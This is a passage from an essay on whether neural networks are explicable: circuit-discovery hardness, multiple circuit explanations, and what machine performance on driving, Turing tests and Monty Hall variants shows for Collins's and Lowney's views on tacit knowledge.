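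Suppose a network has 300 units in a fixed order, and all 300 give the right output while an empty set does not. The investigator tests the first 150. If they work, she tests the first 75, and if they fail, she tests the first 225. After about nine such tests, she has two sets that differ by one unit, and only the larger works. The larger set therefore fails without that unit, but it may also contain many unnecessary ones.

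Adolfi and colleagues think this helps explain the mixed record of automated circuit discovery. ACDC, a popular program, removes components one at a time when removing them has little effect. Because it is fast, it is unlikely to solve the hard problems in general, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. That would explain why the circuits researchers find often contain unnecessary parts or fail on untested inputs.

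### When the search is easier

These proofs concern the worst case. They translate problems already known to be hard into questions about networks, and a trained network need not resemble the networks that result. The adding network's 512 hidden units have 2^512 subsets, but Nanda and colleagues did not have to try them all because they found a clue in the regular waves in its embedding.

Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks may have structure that makes circuits easier to find. They think the evidence so far is against this, because current methods often give poor results. But poor results could also mean that the methods don't yet use the right structure.

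Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, show what stronger guarantees require in small vision networks. They connected each network to a candidate circuit so that both received the same input. They then used a verification program to try to prove that the two outputs would stay close throughout a small region around each chosen image, not just at sampled points.

For handwritten digits, the usual sampling method took 0.3 seconds and found circuits averaging about 13 neurons, but only 19 per cent of them stayed faithful throughout the region. The verified circuits averaged 16 neurons and all stayed faithful, but each took about ten minutes to find. For small colour photographs, sampling took 0.2 seconds and the verified method took about 50 minutes. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verification is still limited for state-of-the-art models.

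They also prove that if adding parts to a working circuit never breaks it, removing parts one at a time ends with a circuit that has no smaller working circuit inside it. Their toy example, simplified here from six parts to three, shows how this method can fail without that condition. A network combines three parts by exclusive-or. The first part passes on x2, and the other two each pass on x1. The two copies of x1 cancel, so the output is x2. Removing any one part changes the output, so a search that removes one part at a time keeps all three, although the first would be enough by itself.

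Finding the smallest circuit of all is harder. Hadad and colleagues translate this task into another NP-complete problem, for which existing programs often work well even though they do badly in the worst case. In some of their tests, this produced a circuit they could prove was as small as possible.

In *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, an earlier conference paper on abstract biological networks, Adolfi and van Rooij (2023) call the hardness that remains after removing other obstacles "intrinsic and irreducible". "Irreducible" here describes the work of finding a circuit, not a network structure that the parts cannot account for, so it does not support Lowney's claim.

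### Several explanations of one network

Even if a search succeeds, there may be more than one explanation to find. The two exclusive-or networks give the same answers in different ways, and a single network can contain both of them. Let Network C have the hidden units of A and B, with labels for what they detect, and an output that comes on when

(at least one) − (both) + (first only) + (second only) > 0.5

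The total is 2 when exactly one input is on and 0 otherwise. If an investigator removes the two units from Network B, the total for exactly one input falls to 1, which is still enough. The same happens if she removes the two units from Network A instead. Of the 16 possible subsets of the hidden units, six give all four right answers:

- "at least one" and "both", with neither, either or both of the other two units (four subsets)
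- "first only" and "second only", with or without "both" (two subsets)

The original pairs from A and B are the smallest of these, and they share no units. An investigator who found only one pair might report it as the mechanism.

Méloux and colleagues (2025) enumerated explanations like this for small networks they had trained on toy tasks. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) recounts their finding that several circuits could meet the field's usual criteria at once, as could several interpretations of what a circuit computes and several ways of matching the causes in a network to an algorithm. This revives Quine's challenge. Davies answered it by looking at a system's internal causes, but here investigators can look at all of them and still have several accounts that pass the tests.

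Some of these accounts may differ only in wording. In Network A, someone can read the state of h2 as the answer to "are both on?" or to "is at least one off?", and the two readings describe the same cause. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) makes the more general point that re-encoding a circuit's internal variables, or adding one that has no effect on the output, produces a formally different causal model that fits the network equally well. The two pairs in Network C differ more deeply, because only one of them contains a unit for "both".

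Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for such alternatives in the language model GPT-2. One task was to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. They found a set of connections that did this with all the others switched off, then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections from the first set. The two sets had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, with 96 in common, and the model chose the right name every time with either set. After 20 such searches, only 11 connections appeared in every set.

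This does not mean that GPT-2 contains two independent mechanisms for choosing the name. When Chen and colleagues removed only the first set, accuracy fell to 46 per cent, about chance, even though 1,193 of the second set's 1,289 connections remained. Either the missing 96 are important or connections outside the second set interfere with it. A set that can do the task alone may therefore be unable to do it when the rest of the model is running.

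Chen and colleagues also found a chain of three connections that chose the right name 87 per cent of the time. They emphasise that none of the three is indispensable, since removing any one from the full model left accuracy at 99.8 per cent or more. But removing any two cut it to about 31 per cent. When they excluded all three from their searches, they found good replacements only by searching separately for each of the task's two sentence patterns.

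### Can better tests separate them?

Different circuits may still carry out the same computation. Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for copying a repeated sequence from five openly available language models. When they varied how common the words were, they found circuits with different connections, but connections found with one group of words generally also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most groups' circuits recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance.

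To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task that required two different rules, and the tests distinguished the two. The study provides good evidence that different-looking circuits can do the same job, at least in a simple copying task. It did not test for differences in the features inside a component.

Other work finds less agreement. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that varying seven reasonable choices in how to analyse circuits produced circuits that were not functionally interchangeable. *Certified Circuits* (2026) warns that a circuit can change when researchers illustrate the same concept with different examples, and proposes a method that guarantees some stability. Researchers therefore have to test in each case whether two circuits are equivalent.

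One way to rule out competing explanations is to require a circuit to reproduce more of what the network does. Six subsets of Network C's hidden units give the right yes-or-no answers, but only the complete set also gives the right totals, 0 and 2. Chen and colleagues found a similar effect with one search method. When circuits only had to choose the right name, the two least similar shared 6 per cent of their combined connections. When circuits had to match the model's probabilities for every word, this rose to 34 per cent. The drawback of a stricter test is a longer explanation, which in Network C means the whole network.

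Investigators can also choose a better intervention. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) found 12 hidden units that seemed to help a small language model name capital cities. Setting them to 0 reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27 per cent, while doing the same to 12 random units had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 units' values with those from questions about other countries had almost no effect, because the values hardly varied between questions. The model depended on these units' output, but there was no evidence that they carried information about any particular capital.

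Yavuz's second experiment used questions with an unstated middle step. He copied 12 units' values from a question about that step to try to make the model give the middle step as its answer. For example, the model might answer "Simba" instead of "Scar" to a question about *The Lion King*. He tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 units. Across three models, the whole group changed the model's preferred answer in 28 cases. In 17 of those cases, two subsets with no unit in common could each change it.

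This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model weakly preferred its original answer, but in only 4 of the 13 where its preference was stronger. That would make sense, because many different small changes can reverse a weak preference. However, the study was small, and Yavuz chose the cut-off between weak and strong after seeing some of the results.

No single test can rule out every alternative explanation. *Position* (2026), a paper about causal claims in mechanistic interpretability, lists assumptions that researchers often leave unstated when they replace activations. One is that the parts they study include all the causal pathways, and another is that the replacement does not activate a dormant circuit.

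Some explanations that seem to compete also answer different questions. An engineer who wants a smaller copy of Network C can use either pair. If the engineer instead wants to know which single hidden unit would cause an error if it were stuck at 0, the answer is the unit "both". That fault makes the network wrongly answer 1 when both inputs are on, while any other hidden unit can be stuck at 0 without changing an answer. Adolfi and colleagues similarly match kinds of circuit to what people want to do with them, such as predicting a network's behaviour or changing it.

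Network C still has a determinate causal structure, because its weights and thresholds settle what would happen under each of these interventions. Investigators get several answers only when they look for a small sufficient part, because the network has more than one. Chen and colleagues reject a "naively reductionist view" that attributes a task to a single sparse and indispensable circuit. But Collins needs only the complete causes to be explicable, and they may include many overlapping circuits.

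Non-uniqueness is also a problem for emergentists, because if several higher-level descriptions fit a network equally well, it is hard to say that one of them captures the organisation the lower-level account leaves out. An emergentist could reply that the real organisation is whatever the descriptions have in common, such as "exclusive-or" for both pairs in Network C. But anyone who has the complete record and knows what 0 and 1 stand for can work out what the descriptions have in common.

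### Behaviour with no short description

Some networks may have no short explanation. A large enough network could compute any table that gives a yes-or-no answer for each combination of 20 on-off inputs. Each table has 1,048,576 answers, which can be written as one binary digit each, so there are 2^1,048,576 different tables. But there are fewer than 2^1,048,567 binary descriptions at least ten digits shorter than a table. Since each description can specify at most one table, fewer than one table in 500 can be shortened by even ten digits.

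Useful networks are not random samples from these tables, because a network that does well on examples it was not trained on must have picked up some regularity, which can shorten its description. But a large language model, like NETtalk with its irregular spellings, may combine general methods with a vast number of separate facts, so a complete account would be long even if parts of it were simple.

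It is also very hard to show that a particular network has no short description. Failing to find one proves little, because the network may have a regularity that nobody has thought of. Mathematicians have proved that no procedure can find the length of the shortest description for every string.

A short description of a network also doesn't necessarily explain it. The program that trained the adding network, together with its random starting numbers, can be much shorter than the list of trained weights. On suitable hardware, it would reproduce those weights exactly. But someone could read the whole program and never learn that the network adds by rotating numbers around circles.

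A network with no short description seems to count against the emergentist. Higher-level organisation should let people give a short description of a system, such as "it adds by rotating", instead of listing its parts. If no description is much shorter than the complete record, there is no such pattern for the record to leave out. Lowney could say that organisation need not make a description shorter, but he would then need another way to show that it is there.

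Such a network need not be weakly emergent, because anyone can look up an answer in a random table without simulating anything. The Game of Life is the reverse case, since its rules are short but its behaviour is hard to predict. A large network could both require a long description and be hard to predict, and a reductionist could accept this because the lower-level causes would still determine everything the network does.

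Collins's claim would be much less interesting if the shortest written explanation of a network were about as long as the complete record of it. Calling the network explicable in principle would then add little to saying that someone can copy it. Reading a billion weights at one number a second would take about 32 years, and the reader would probably still not understand the network.

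## What machine performance shows

Even if nobody can read a full explanation of a large network, we might still learn something from what it does. Collins counts building a machine that does what people do as one way of making their skill explicit. If a machine came to do something that he thinks requires collective knowledge, he would have to count that knowledge as explicable. So it matters which tasks he and other critics said machines could not do, and whether machines have since done them.

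### Driving, chess and Pavlov's dog

Lowney reports that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a leading critic of early artificial intelligence, claimed computers could never drive cars. Dreyfus thought that computers need explicit instructions, and that driving relies on human skills nobody can lay out in that form. He did not base his claim on how complicated driving is.

Collins gave a different reason in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*. By Lowney's account, he argued that computers would never drive through traffic to a destination, because this takes social knowledge that no algorithm can capture. A distinction in Collins and Thorne's *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (2026) helps to explain this. A salute is "mimeomorphic", because a soldier can make the same movement every time, while a greeting is "polimorphic", because it has to change with the occasion, and people may take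 the wrong one as a joke or an insult. Keeping a car in its lane is like a salute, but working out whether another driver's wave means "go ahead" is more like a greeting.

Driverless cars now carry paying passengers through city traffic. Lowney asks whether Dreyfus and Collins were wrong and answers "Not really", because he thinks both identified important human skills. But they were wrong about driving. Dreyfus misjudged what computers could do. A network can learn a skill from examples without anyone spelling it out first, so its success is compatible with his view that nobody can spell it out.

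It is harder to say where Collins went wrong. Either driving in traffic takes less social knowledge than he thought, or the machines have acquired some. We can't tell which from the number of trips, because most trips may never require such knowledge. Better evidence would be how well the cars drive in places where drivers have unfamiliar customs, and how often people have to step in.

Dreyfus also predicted, wrongly, that no computer would ever beat a grandmaster at chess. Collins (2024) partly defends him in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*. Dreyfus thought that grandmasters see the board as a whole, whereas computers have to search a tree of moves and replies that soon becomes too large. Everyone was surprised that a computer could win by searching only a little further ahead and estimating the strength of each position. The computer's victory therefore did not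 show that grandmasters play by searching.

Collins claims that a trained network does no more than Pavlov's dog. Better performance could not refute this, because the claim is about what kind of process training is. But in 2024 he also wrote that the new networks undergo something much closer to human socialisation than earlier programs did. He grants less to dogs, which grow up in human families but never learn to talk.

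### Deliberate misspellings

In *Artifictional Intelligence* (2018), Collins argued that deep learning, the method behind today's networks, was not close to human-level intelligence. Baum's *Deep Learning and the Sociology of Human-Level Artificial Intelligence* (2020) describes him as an outsider to the field arguing against the optimism that its recent success had encouraged.

Collins said, as one example, that a computer can't tell when somebody has misspelled a word on purpose, because this takes collective tacit knowledge. Lowney's paper contains a good test case. While discussing this example, he writes that extra code might allow words to be "misspeled" under certain conditions, and most readers will see the joke. Elsewhere he writes "uspecifiability", which looks like a slip. A simple spelling checker would flag both. A fair test would give a language model many new pairs like this,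 which could not have been discussed in its training data, and ask which mistakes were deliberate.

Collins allowed that programmers might fix this fault with some extra lines of code. Lowney replies that the fix only flattens the skill after the event and does not rule out that collective knowledge was involved. That seems right for code written by hand, since the programmer has to understand the joke before writing the exception. But nobody writes an exception for each joke into a language model, so if a model passed the trial, its success would need another explanation.

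### Turing tests in English and Finnish

Collins also set a demanding version of the Turing test as a condition for human-like intelligence. Alan Turing started from a parlour game in which a judge questions a man and a woman, both hidden, and the man pretends to be the woman. He proposed putting a machine in the man's place and asking whether the judge would be wrong as often. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that the familiar figures of five minutes and 70 per cent come from Turing's separate prediction about machines around the year 2000 and are not the standard for passing.

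PsyPost's *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* describes a test by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen in which a judge chats by text with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes. In results released in 2025, judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time and Meta's Llama 3.1 56 per cent of the time. They picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23 per cent of the time. Judges who could not tell the difference would pick the program half the time, so these judges found GPT-4.5 more convincing than real people. The researchers had instructed GPT-4.5 and Llama 3.1 to play a particular kind of person.

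Five minutes of small talk is not a very demanding test. *Cultural Competence in Context* (Segersven and Henttonen, 2026) reports a longer one, based on the "imitation games" that Collins and others developed to study human groups. In these games, a member of one group usually tries to pass as a member of another. Collins, who spent 45 years studying gravitational wave physicists, says he has twice passed as one.

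In May 2026, 36 people in Finland each questioned another participant and ChatGPT 5.2 in Finnish. The games had no time limit and lasted 30 to 100 minutes. Segersven and Henttonen gave the model the same description of the experiment as the human players and had it write its own role prompt. They expected it to fail because its training data probably contained much less Finnish than English and everyday Finnish differs markedly from formal Finnish.

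It passed by the standard they had set in advance. In their final judgements, 17 people were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided, which gives an identification ratio of

(17 − 16) / 36 ≈ 0.03

where 1 means that every judge was right and 0 is what guessing would give. But with so few judges, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere between about −0.30 and 0.36. At 0.36, with nobody undecided, about two judges in three would be right. The experiment therefore shows that the model was hard to identify, but it is weak evidence that nobody could reliably tell it from a Finn.

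The judges also gave a reason for their choice after each question, and some kinds of reason worked better than others.

| What the judge relied on | Number of judgements | Identification ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Language, such as slang and grammar | 58 | −0.35 |
| Signs of a personal self, such as memories and tastes | 73 | 0.14 |
| Known abilities and limits of language models | 24 | 0.29 |
| Signs of a body in a physical place | 14 | 0.00 |
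| Consistency with earlier answers | 9 | −0.11 |

Judges did worst when they relied on language. Segersven and Henttonen illustrate this with an exchange in which the judge's reasons were a missing comma and colloquial word forms, which they translate with words like "gonna". The model could apparently break the rules of written Finnish in ways that Finns found natural. Recognising when somebody else breaks a rule on purpose is a different ability, though probably related.

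However, these judges were looking for a machine, not somebody unfamiliar with Finnish life. The same exchange began with a question about what advice the respondent would give their ten-year-old self, which tests little that only a Finn would know. In an earlier game among rock climbers, a language model got the slang and the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. Segersven and Henttonen stress that the result depends on the judges as well as the imitator. A demanding test would need judges who know which questions expose an outsider.

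### What Collins now says about language models

In 2011, Collins explained that by calling collective knowledge inexplicable "as far as we can foresee", he meant that incremental steps from what we know now won't make it explicable. Neural networks date from the 1950s, and he links their revival to a large increase in cheap computing power. If language models have acquired some collective knowledge, they did so through something close to the incremental progress he thought would not be enough. He had not offered his view as a prophecy, though, and in 2024 he defended saying that machines will "never" do something, because everybody learns something when the critic turns out to be wrong.

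Collins argues in a 2024 article that language models still lack the earliest stage of socialisation. Children learn to speak in small, trusting groups, where people give things the same names every time. Collins speculates that this is also how they learn what truth is. A language model learns from the internet, which contains opinions of every kind. When Collins asked ChatGPT who he was, it listed six books. One did not seem to exist, two had altered versions of other writers' titles, and another had a mistake in the title and the wrong date.

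He doesn't blame such errors on a lack of consciousness. He thinks a conscious newborn who could miraculously read, but had only the internet to learn from, would not form a stable picture of the world either. He allows that a machine that could understand speech and recognise objects might one day grow up in a family. For now, he says, companies socialise their models after the initial training, by having people rate their answers.

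Collins has since applied the argument to science with Thorne. He once sent gravitational wave physicists a paper that challenged their whole approach. It was professionally written, but they recognised it as fringe work and ignored it, partly because they had never heard of the author or the journal, and partly because of signs in the style that nobody could state as a rule. Collins and Thorne think that scientists learn to judge papers this way mainly by talking to one another in small groups, and language models have no access to those conversations. The models do well where the written record is settled. All 18 that they asked rejected the claim that vaccines cause autism.

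In April 2025, Collins and Thorne also ran a small experiment with the Monty Hall problem. In the usual version, a contestant chooses one of three boxes, knowing that one holds a car and the others hold goats. The host opens another box to reveal a goat and offers the contestant the chance to switch. The first box has a 1/3 chance of holding the car, so the remaining box has a 2/3 chance, and a contestant who wants the car should switch. They asked 20 language models what the contestant should do if the game took place after the apocalypse. All 20 said "switch". All ten people whose answers they analysed considered that a goat might now be worth more than a car. Somebody who wants a goat should stay with the first box, which has a 2/3 chance of holding one.

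The contrast is striking, but the comparison has weaknesses. Fourteen people replied, and Collins and Thorne left out four, including one who answered only "yes" and one who answered "no" without giving a reason. They had also explained the standard puzzle to these people beforehand, which may have drawn attention to how the new version differed. The 20 models included six versions of ChatGPT and four of Google's Gemini, so they were not 20 independent cases. Several generations of models have also appeared since then.

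Collins and Thorne expect later models to get the puzzle right because people will have discussed it in writing or developers will have inserted the answer, not because the models reason better. As a precedent, they cite ChatGPT's advice in 2023 to switch even when the doors were made of glass and the contestant could see the car, which a later version got right. But Collins then tried a version in which the doors were ordinary and the goats defecated on their way into the boxes. ChatGPT handled it perfectly, and he and Thorne admit that how it did so "remains a puzzle".

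Probably nobody had discussed that version online, so something the model had learned must have carried over to a new case, as the adding network's method did to sums outside its training data. Collins and Thorne do not deny that better designs and training improve models, but they claim that some apparent gains in cleverness come from changes in what people have written. That is plausible, but they go further and conclude that models fail "as soon as new kinds of questions are asked".

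Researchers could test the explanation with a model whose training data ended before the apocalypse puzzle became public, as long as the developers had not added the answer and the model could not search the internet. If its answer took the value of a goat into account, people's discussion of the puzzle could not be the reason.

Collins, Thorne and two colleagues have since listed 13 kinds of failure in *More Problems of Large Language Models in Comparison with Human Knowledge* (2026). According to Cardiff Metropolitan University's *New research identifies fundamental weaknesses in AI language models* (2026), they argue that people learn from an early age when to admit uncertainty, whereas models have a "response imperative", a tendency to answer even without a reliable basis.

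### Three readings of one success

If a language model passed a much harder test, with expert judges questioning it for weeks about customs that nobody has written down, Lowney says this would mean for Collins that the collective knowledge involved was explicable all along. But Lowney himself thinks the machine might have "risen to a yet higher emergent status". Thornton's objection about the cycling robot would also apply, because a person who knows how late a guest may arrive, but can't say how she knows, would be no better able to say it after the machine succeeded.

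The same performance fits all three. For Collins, the machine has reproduced what people do, so their knowledge is explicable in the sense that it can be mechanized. But this is less straightforward than it was for the paint sprayer. If the model learned customs by immersion in what people say, it learned them somewhat as a child does, and nobody thinks children make their society's customs explicit by growing up. Collins could point out that engineers can copy the model but not the child, but copying the model doesn't explain its ability. His recent work with Thorne suggests another account, in which people, rather than the models, make their shared understanding explicit by writing it down, and the models then absorb it.

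Lowney's view does not depend on machines failing, because he thinks different materials can support the same ability, just as birds, bees and squirrels get through the air in different ways. He also notes that Polanyi considered the Turing test irrelevant while accepting that a machine might deceive us. A machine's success therefore neither refutes Lowney's view nor supports it.

The three readings conflict less than they seem to, because they address different questions. Collins asks whether a mechanism can perform the task, Lowney asks whether an account of the mechanism leaves anything out, and Thornton asks what the human knower can say. More machine performance of the same kind would not help decide between them.

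Researchers would have to look inside the model to support Collins's stronger claim, that scientists can explain the skill. They might find a state that distinguishes jokes from slips, alter it, and check that the model now treats "misspeled" and other jokes of this kind as slips. If their account also predicted the model's judgements in unfamiliar social situations, they would have explained part of its skill and not just reproduced it.

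Lowney expects explanations to need endless refinement as exceptions turn up. Researchers could count the corrections their explanation needs each time they test it on new situations. If the number falls each time, there is less that could be impossible to explain. If the number never falls, that would fit Lowney's view, but it would also fit a model that had learned many separate facts.

To learn about people from a model, researchers would have to compare the two. If both make the same mistakes and the same changes of wording mislead both, an account of the model may partly apply to people. In the apocalypse puzzle, people and models gave sharply different answers. Even a perfect match would not answer Thornton's argument, because if someone learned from the account how she does something, the account would not have been part of what she already knew.

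### Machines with purposes of their own

Lowney leaves open whether machines could become conscious. Since he thinks different materials can support the same higher-level property, he can't rule out consciousness in silicon. But he doubts it will come from more processing power alone. He thinks a conscious machine would need the right bodily functions, the right social interactions and some autonomy. To be like a human, he thinks, it would also need emotional intelligence.

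He doubts that it is like anything to be Siri or Claude. He thinks people supply the meaning of such systems' inputs and outputs, while the systems only manipulate representations. He thinks an organism, unlike a machine, has its own purposes, so some differences in its surroundings matter to it whether or not anyone is watching. If people did build a machine with its own intentions, he would count it as another irreducible being rather than conclude that humans are reducible to mechanisms.
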